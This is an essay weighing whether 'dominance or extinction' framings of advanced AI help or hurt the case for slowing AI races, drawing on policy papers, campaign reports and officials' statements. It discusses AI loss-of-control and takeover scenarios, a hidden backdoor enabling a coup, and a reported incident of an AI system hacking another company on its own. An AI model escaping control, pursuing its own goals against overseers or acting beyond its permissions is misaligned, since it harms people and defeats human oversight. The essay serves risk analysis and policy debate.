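# Do "dominance or extinction" framings help or hurt the case for slowing AI races?

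## The two-outcome picture of advanced AI and its alternatives

Companies and governments are spending heavily to build artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses human experts. Many people who argue about where this leads use a binary framing, in which either one country or company gains lasting dominance over everyone else, or humanity loses control of the technology and dies out. A multi-outcome framing includes other outcomes, such as war, a power grab inside one country, a gradual loss of human influence, a lasting balance of power, or slow and fairly ordinary change. Some advocates of a slowdown (a deliberate reduction in the pace of the most advanced AI development, by one actor or by agreement) use the binary framing because it conveys the stakes. Critics say it gives governments a reason to race.

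### The basic terms

The dispute concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They define superintelligence as AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved quickly to earlier dates since then, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

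A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor overpower all the others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set the bar at "complete world domination". That requires much more than having the best AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that against a nuclear-armed rival, superintelligence would have to destroy the rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

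In an AI race, states or companies compete to build the most capable AI first and sacrifice some safety to do so. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government that races avoids any rule that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. A sceptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated them only weakly plausible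 but recommended continued monitoring. Loss of control is also distinct from extinction, and the binary framing usually omits the argument needed to show that one would lead to the other.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how someone describes a thing, even though the thing itself is the same. For example, shoppers tend to think better of minced beef labeled "75 percent lean" than of beef labeled "25 percent fat", though both labels give the same information. Descriptions of AI outcomes fit this definition less closely. The possible outcomes are the same whichever ones a speaker mentions, but adding war or a domestic coup to the list may tell the listener something new. If the longer list changes a senator's mind, the cause could be either the wording or the new information.

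### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert statements about AGI and superintelligence into schools of thought, two of which correspond to the two outcomes in the "dominance or extinction" framing. Its authors work at ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, and at Conjecture, a London AI company that has campaigned on the same side. They are participants in the debate they map, but readers can check the sorting against the experts' own words.

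Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, some of them between 2026 and 2029, and expect its operators to keep it under control. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, each advance the leader makes will speed up the next, so even a small lead will widen until nobody can close it. The leader would also use these systems for military research and gain the means to disable every rival's defences cheaply and at little risk. It could then shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and hold its position indefinitely.

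Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept nearly all of this about speed and power. But they expect no one to end up in control, because they think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of ensuring that an AI system acts in accordance with its operators' goals. They expect extinction to follow because almost any goal a superintelligence might pursue would take energy, materials and computing infrastructure, and pursuing it would eventually divert what humans need to live. Amadori and colleagues concede that their label is a little too narrow, since the doctrine also covers the collapse of civilisation and the permanent subjugation of surviving humans.

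The replacement doctrine is the broadest. Its adherents usually expect slower progress and think AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the basic order of states and markets. They do not expect any country to overpower all the others, or AI to kill everyone. They see the problems of control as accountability and misuse, such as who answers for an algorithm's decision or who profits from manipulating voters. Some expect great prosperity, while others expect mass unemployment.

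The first two schools agree on more than the timetable. Amadori and colleagues write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term also think humans could not contain one whose goals nobody had managed to align. The dominance and extinction schools therefore differ on a single technical forecast, whether alignment will be solved in time. Someone who believes everything an extinction theorist says about AI's speed and power, but is more hopeful about the engineering, already accepts all the premises of the dominance doctrine.

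Individuals also combine views from different schools. Many who expect dominance also see a substantial chance of catastrophe. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predict dramatic progress within a few years, but both have written essays in which AI automates most work and the geopolitical order stays roughly as it is.

### Three messages that sound alike

Speakers combine dominance and extinction in at least three ways, and the advice that follows differs each time.

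The "we dominate or they do" framing assumes that somebody will win the race. It holds that if China gets superintelligence first, it will dictate terms to the United States for good, so the United States should clear the obstacles and get there first. The best-known statement of this view is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce as lopsided a result. When a reporter asked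 President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

"We win or we all die" makes safety depend on having a lead. Someone using this framing would argue that a neck-and-neck race leaves nobody time to make these systems safe, so we should build a long lead now and use part of it for caution. The same chapter of *Situational Awareness* also argues that the United States could pause for, say, six months at the most dangerous moment if it had a two-year lead, but would have no margin with a two-month lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei proposed a milder version, in which democracies deny autocracies advanced chips and "spend" the resulting buffer on building more carefully. This message includes a slowdown, but only later and only for the leader.

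In the "whoever wins, everyone dies" framing, advanced AI built with today's methods would kill Americans and Chinese alike, so no country should build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so using it to seek a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. On this view, a country gains nothing by building it first and has no reason to hurry.

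A speech that mentions both extinction and China could convey any of these messages, and listeners may not hear the one the speaker intended. A speaker's message can also change. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted the industry to slow down and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He attributed the change to a worry that had grown over a few months about AI's ability to improve itself. In July an OpenAI system had also hacked into another company on its own. New facts seem to explain much of the change, rather than a new way of describing old ones.

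### What a longer list adds

Writers who reject the two-ending picture add several outcomes to it:

- Preventive war. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike first, a danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) stress in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either nuclear-armed superpower would go to war over activity that still looks harmless, but think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.
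- A power grab inside the winning country. Amadori and colleagues call these "snap coups". An engineer who hides a backdoor in a superintelligent system, for instance, could end up commanding it, and with it the state.
- Gradual loss of human influence. Every AI system may do what its users ask while competition pushes firms and ministries to hand over one decision after another, until human wishes no longer steer the result.
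- Cumulative breakdown. A run of smaller disruptions wears down institutions until they fail together.
- A lasting balance of power. No country gains a decisive advantage, perhaps because the nuclear powers pool their AI work under inspection, or because each can sabotage the others' projects until they reach a treaty.
- Slow change. Superintelligence arrives gradually enough for societies to adapt, or AI develops as the replacement doctrine predicts.

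Considering more outcomes does not necessarily make the picture more comforting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name five catastrophic risks, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They argue that the five rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, gives its author's rough personal probabilities for three endings. It puts a two-thirds chance on the leading project trying for sole dominance, with a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. It puts the remaining one-third chance on an attempt at a shared order, with a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 percent chance of one dominant power, 25 percent of a lasting balance and 58 percent of humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

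The numbers are guesses, but a speaker can name more outcomes and still rank catastrophe first. The extra outcome also changes the advice. According to the essay, seeking sole dominance calls for secrecy and speed, while a balance calls for verification, transparency and some trust between nuclear powers. People offered only dominance or extinction never hear of an outcome that the second set of policies could lead to. A fair test of the two framings would have to keep alarm equal and vary only the number of outcomes, because otherwise it would mostly measure the effect of frightening people more or less.

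### Three effects, and on whom

A message about AI can change a listener's risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. It can also change their willingness to cooperate with a rival, for instance by signing an agreement with Beijing and relying on it. And it can change their policy preferences, meaning which measures they would support, such as a treaty, chip export controls or a crash programme.

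The belief that superintelligence would be immensely powerful can make people more worried about its risks but less willing to cooperate. A legislator who comes to hold this belief has new reason to fear both losing control of superintelligence and China getting it first, and she will expect Chinese leaders to reason the same way about her own country. A treaty then seems more necessary to her but harder to trust. Aschenbrenner used this argument to dismiss hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the payoffs, above all on what a winner could expect to gain. Rendall and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction underestimate the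 danger of rogue AI, but their complacency also makes a preventive war less likely.

Policy preference does not simply follow from the other two, because an official can take the risk seriously, support safety rules at home and still want to win the race. According to ABC News, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that AI needed "some guardrails" and that the United States must not lose its edge over China.

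The most important audience here is elites, meaning people with direct influence on policy, such as legislators, officials, military officers, senior staff, advisers and company leaders. This includes a committee aide who drafts an AI bill but not a well-informed voter. Elites have professional duties and public commitments that bear on the subject, so applying a finding about voters to them requires further argument.

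No published study appears to have directly tested whether decision-makers are more willing to slow an AI race, or more inclined to speed it up, when they are told that advanced AI ends in dominance or extinction than when they are told about a wider range of outcomes. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from strategic models of when fear favours restraint, survey experiments with the public, a survey of national security practitioners, statements by legislators and officials, the history of all-or-nothing warnings about nuclear weapons, and the record of AI safety campaigns since 2023.

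## The case that stark alternatives help the argument for slowing down

Campaigners who want a slowdown have several independent reasons for describing AI in stark terms. Most depend on what the listener already believes, so it matters how well each one persuades someone who accepts the dominance half of the message but doubts the extinction half.

### Turning the hawks' premises against them

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* for people who already want to race. They grant, without defending, two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect a race to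 go badly, because a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

The first danger is war. If a US project could break nuclear deterrence, China or Russia would see it as a threat to the survival of the state and would have reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project finished. They might use hackers or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the fighting limited, and prefer the risk of escalation to permanent helplessness. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

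They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing towards it, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its project. But it would need enormous amounts of power, construction and specialised equipment, which a foreign intelligence service could hardly miss.
- China might hold its fire because it thinks it can win. But that requires a very close contest, in which neither side has a lead to spend on safety.

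Chinese agents could shrink the American lead by stealing the research, as Soviet agents stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. Loss of control is also more likely because a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability. With gradual progress, rivals would catch up or step in before anyone gained such an advantage. A sudden jump leaves engineers little time to devise new ways to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on one orders of magnitude stronger. A race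 also draws money and people away from research on control.

The third danger arises even if the engineers succeed. The few people who control the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. They could stage a coup with little to stop them. A project run quickly and in secret, with no public say, could end the liberal democracy that advocates of racing usually say they want to protect from authoritarian rule.

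Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other was holding back too. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same, so even very imperfect inspection could be enough. Katzke and Futerman think inspection would be fairly easy because the largest data centres are visible from outside, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that.

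Katzke and Futerman also give an example that weakens their argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 percent for waiting, so a government that cares only about its own survival would build. Katzke and Futerman reply that both governments would still prefer a deal under which neither builds. The example also leaves out the risks of war and a coup at home. If these made building more than ten percentage points riskier, waiting would be the safer choice even without a deal.

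This makes the argument unusually persuasive to a listener who accepts only half of it. Someone who believes in decisive advantage and thinks the engineers will keep control must still worry about a Chinese strike and an American dictator. But these outcomes are additions to dominance and extinction, and a speaker who presented only those two would leave out the dangers most likely to move a listener who trusts the engineers.

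The argument's weakest part is its assumption about motives. Katzke and Futerman say that a race in self-defence makes no sense if China has not yet grasped the stakes. But a hawk who expects China to grasp them in two years could still want to race now, and so could one who wants supremacy for its own sake. The Trump administration may want more than its own survival. Rendall and colleagues observe that it has declared "global AI dominance" as a goal and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

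### If the AI itself wins

In an ordinary arms race, two countries keep buying weapons, neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. Neither dares to stop alone, because whoever stops will lose. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in a May 2023 essay for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, that one side can at least in theory win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Rushing can then be a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself.

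Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person worries that Bob will run, and thinks "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". This picture is more hopeful than the binary framing because everyone could reach the riches. It is also more hedged, since Grace listed several things that determine whether rushing is a mistake, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect the other, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. The last factor is a problem for anyone who pairs extinction with dominance, because telling listeners that the loser of the race will live under permanent foreign rule makes second place a disaster and gives them a reason to run.

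Yudkowsky and Soares argue with few hedges in their 2025 book that it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to make such a system want what its makers want. They set out the political consequences in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It. They call AI development "a race to suicide". They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. They argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would want a treaty and help enforce it. If one government remained unconvinced, a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia could warn that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. Yudkowsky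 and Soares accept that enforcement might require military force, or even war.

ControlAI makes the same appeal to smaller countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) calls superintelligence a "universal extinction threat" and concludes that superpowers and middle powers both have reason to join a coalition against it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts terms for such a coalition. The United States and China would lead other countries in restricting dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training, while still allowing people to use today's safe applications.

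The argument would be very strong if everyone believed its premise, but it requires the listener to think extinction very likely, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They concede that a government that saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to go ahead, though they think the true odds of extinction are far higher.

Many experts give odds closer to the reckless government's. Grace reported in TIME that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, which means slightly more than half put the chance lower. A legislator who defers to those researchers could take the risk very seriously and still settle on odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say some governments would gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026)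 uses game theory to reach a similar condition, in which a moratorium becomes possible when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

Some officials might take worse odds than that. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman also quote Compton, but their argument does not rely on governments thinking like him.

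A legislator would also have to believe that the other side is afraid. An American senator who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone still has to ask whether Chinese leaders agree, because a rival who sees a 5 percent risk might sign a treaty and keep building in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to prevent this with monitoring and, if necessary, force. A senator who supports their plan therefore also has to accept some risk of war, which the slogan about everyone dying doesn't mention.

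### Three endings if nobody cooperates

Some campaigners arrive at stark alternatives by working through what would happen if governments made no agreement at all. They assume that access to the best AI would matter more than anything else in deciding which countries come out on top, especially once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. The argument then proceeds in four steps:

1. Each superpower puts state money and state security behind its AI developers, or takes them over, because it cannot afford to lose.
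2. The leader pulls further ahead, since the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI.
3. If progress is predictable, or the leader's work is visible, the country behind realises that waiting will only weaken its position. It may attack the leader's AI programme, which starts a war between superpowers.
4. If no attack comes, the leading programme continues until its AI could overpower everyone. Either the operators control it and their country dominates the world, or they lose control and humanity dies out or is permanently disempowered.

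This analysis assumes that nobody cooperates and reaches three possible endings: dominance, extinction (or something close to it) and war. Unlike a slogan, it lets a sceptical official see where each ending comes from and which step to dispute. It also shows what governments could change, since a listener who dislikes all three endings has a reason to drop the assumption that nobody cooperates. "Dominance or extinction" on its own sounds like a forecast, and people who hear it may not realise that an agreement could avoid both.

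The argument is bleakest for countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom, which have little chance of competing and cannot force a superpower to stop. They could side with one, but this pays off only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. Even then, they would have no recourse if it later turned on them. A Canadian legislator who accepts every step of the argument therefore sees no good outcome among the three, while an American legislator who trusts American engineers sees one that looks quite good. The argument will probably build more support for a slowdown in Canada than in the United States, although the decision depends much more on the United States.

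Step 2 is the most open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would make any technological lead short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If either is right, the leader may never be able to overpower its rivals, and a lasting balance of power becomes possible again. Proponents of the four-step argument also acknowledge that if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the future becomes harder to predict, and the dangers include mass manipulation, extreme concentration of power, and weaker AI that still upsets nuclear deterrence. The stark endings therefore depend on the forecast that AI research will accelerate itself. That forecast has gained support recently, but an official who rejects it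 has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

### Candour, and a claim people can remember

Campaigners have reasons to speak starkly that come from how they think people listen, as well as from what AI might do. The simplest reason is that they believe what they are saying.

Some people worried about superintelligence advise fellow advocates to talk instead about job losses, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that cools data centres. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction*, gives four reasons not to do this. Listeners notice when someone argues for a worry he considers secondary. Officials are more ready to discuss extinction than nervous advocates assume. Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop superintelligence. And there may not be time to start legislators on familiar problems and work up to this one. Soares describes dinners at which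 guests who were "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

In its 2024 communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said it expected ordinary bargaining to weaken most safety laws until they no longer worked. It thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". On this view, a mild message would fail even if it won votes for a mild bill, because the bill would not prevent those deaths.

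In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares tested this view against SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He recalled urging the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they did not take the advice. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares instead blamed its mildness, since politicians treated the bill as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. If people really believed that everyone was going to die, he wrote, it would look "fishy" to ask for annual reports. He conceded that the episode fitted both views and so could not settle the disagreement.

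Soares found more encouragement in the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. That is a striking result for a book with such a blunt thesis, but the sample is tiny, and someone who dislikes a book can decline to endorse it. Most elected officials who were asked declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none was willing to do so publicly when Soares wrote.

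ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* argues that people do not know about the risk because concerned experts have rarely been straightforward about it, and that most people find the danger intuitive once someone explains it. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of ControlAI's campaign plan, agrees and criticises other organisations for worrying about respectability as though persuasion were the main obstacle. The plan itself, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, therefore proposes designing policies that target superintelligence, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process.

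Legislators also have little time. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefings that she and her ControlAI colleagues gave to British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. About 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. García Martínez found that a dense, technical pitch could persuade someone in the room but be forgotten soon afterwards. Legislators who back a campaign must be able to explain why in their own words, and they will be reluctant to speak about it at all if they cannot easily repeat the message.

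This is good practical advice from someone who has met with lawmakers herself, about a third of whom went on to support the campaign. But her advice differs from the binary framing. She opens with the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and AI company chiefs compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and shows the list of signatories. One of her most memorable lines is "AI is grown, not built", which describes how engineers make these systems. Neither mentions one country dominating the others. Her experience supports a short message about extinction, from a source that legislators respect, and gives no reason to add dominance to it. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that argues against using extinction to win over the public, accepts that it has worked with parliamentarians.

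Soares's rule that people should say what they believe does not favour any particular number of outcomes either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, so they should say so. Someone who thinks a war or a coup is about as likely as extinction should mention those too, even if that makes the message harder to remember.

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but his doubts did not lead him to advocate racing. He thought the authors' proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

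Vice President JD Vance's response was more ambiguous. He had read AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence, when an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to the same MIRI essay, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some of Soares's friends thought Vance sounded intent on racing, but Soares took it as a good sign that he was engaging with the real issues. Vance already knew the argument about losing control, and he hesitated because he feared that China would get there first.

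## The case that they hurt, and the proposal to name more outcomes

Critics of the binary framing would have expected Vance's answer. The main version of the scenario he had read ends with AI killing everyone, yet the danger he raised was Chinese control. Someone who warns a government of dominance or extinction is also telling it that it could win something enormous. Critics fear that officials will pursue that prize and forget the risk of catastrophe.

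### Keeping the prize and dropping the warning

Human extinction caused by a technology has no precedent, and experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause it. Military superiority over China is a much more familiar goal, which legislators already fund and officers already plan for. The claim about decisive advantage may therefore have more influence in government than the claim about extinction, even when the same person makes both.

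Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would gamble on losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they write that if several powers took this gamble, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". To keep any state from achieving AI dominance, they propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

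Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes both the prize and the danger. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power to beat China, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts. But he wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

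Rendall and colleagues find this last step hard to follow. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage the United States could tolerate. The United States would also have to want a safety regime by then. An official could pursue the race exactly as Aschenbrenner proposes and never reach the stage where he calls for caution, because it comes at the end and depends on being far ahead.

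In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording mentions a race and a goal, but no danger from the technology itself. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written by Mateusz with the research group Convergence Analysis, relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the Commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

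Mateusz thinks Aschenbrenner's essay, alongside Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), did more than almost any other document to spread the idea of a race for world domination, and turns to the Commission directly afterwards. The Commission's recommendation came after the essay and strongly resembles it, but nobody has shown that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner. They could have found it in many other places. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". In 2020 the House Armed Services Committee recommended that the country focus on winning "the AI race". In May 2023 Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and 18 months later the Commission applied the same comparison to acquiring AGI.

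The Commission is therefore a good example of officials embracing the AI race without the extinction warning, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the "dominance or extinction" framing, because nobody has established that the commissioners had heard that warning.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a clearer case, since he had certainly heard the warnings of catastrophe. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not, making Chinese dominance the catastrophe to worry about. But Andreessen invests in AI companies and might have opposed regulation however his opponents had phrased their warnings.

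Some other people who worry about China still warn about the dangers of AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence as an existential threat.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

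Critics also think that talk of a race does damage even if nobody starts a crash programme. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, made this argument early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that the description alone could create a climate of insecurity in which governments neglect safety and people who want a broader debate struggle to be heard. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project that could benefit many countries.

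Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, extends the argument to law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains more security by developing AI faster than it loses by giving up oversight. He rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a technological lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that racing without rules makes a country safer.

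He cites the shrinking performance gap between American and Chinese systems, from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, as evidence against a lasting lead. In response to the concern that rules burden companies, he says that companies often find clear governance helpful and that uncertainty about liability can paralyse them. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This seems too simple, since both also depended on subsidies and better batteries. He argues that deregulation undermines security by helping adversaries spread disinformation in the near term, spreading the means to make biological weapons later, and eventually leading countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

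A believer in decisive advantage would probably accept Abiri's figures on the performance gap but deny that they matter, because people still did most of the research when he measured it. If the leader's AI takes over that work, a gap of two percent could widen quickly. Abiri's argument is most useful against officials who want commercial leadership and have no view about superintelligence, because for them a lead that disappears in months is a weak reason to give up safety rules.

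Race talk has also worked best on those officials. Transformer's account of how the idea of an AI race reached Washington draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The account starts in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data and warned that restricting facial recognition would make the United States "fall behind Chinese competitors". Defence contractors used the same warning to ask for larger military AI budgets. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

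Opponents of California's SB 1047 also used this argument. Soares blamed the bill's failure on its mildness, but a website that Andreessen's firm paid for had told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their assembly members. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar case in Congress. The House passed the ban in May, but it never became law, so such arguments don't always succeed.

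None of these speakers mentioned extinction. To blame the binary framing for weak regulation, critics need evidence that the idea of decisive advantage itself pushed officials towards racing. The best evidence comes from the Biden administration. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Some of the people and organisations that shaped the administration's thinking had come to AI through concern about catastrophe. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was one of several people WIRED linked to the controls on selling advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded two of the think tanks involved. Transformer discloses that the foundation,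 now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder.

People who took catastrophe seriously helped bring the idea of decisive advantage into government, and the policy that followed aimed to stop China from gaining that advantage first, which is the pattern critics fear. But Biden's officials wanted to regulate AI as well as win. The administration also issued an executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office and which his adviser David Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies.

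The views of Trump's first AI advisers make the critics' case harder to argue. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Neither view involves a superintelligence that overpowers China. Yet the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan aimed at "global dominance" and called for removing regulatory barriers. If officials race even though they dismiss superintelligence, advocates of a slowdown could stop talking about decisive advantage and still face most of the same opposition.

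Some people have argued both for winning the AI race and for stopping any state from dominating AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, he and two co-authors proposed that rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

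### The possibility that nobody can win

So far the critics' complaint has been about how officials react to the prize. Some critics also doubt that the prize exists. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first.
- The United States can build such an AI soon enough, in today's conditions, to justify the investment.
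- Building it is the best way to make American values prevail, even after rivals have reacted.

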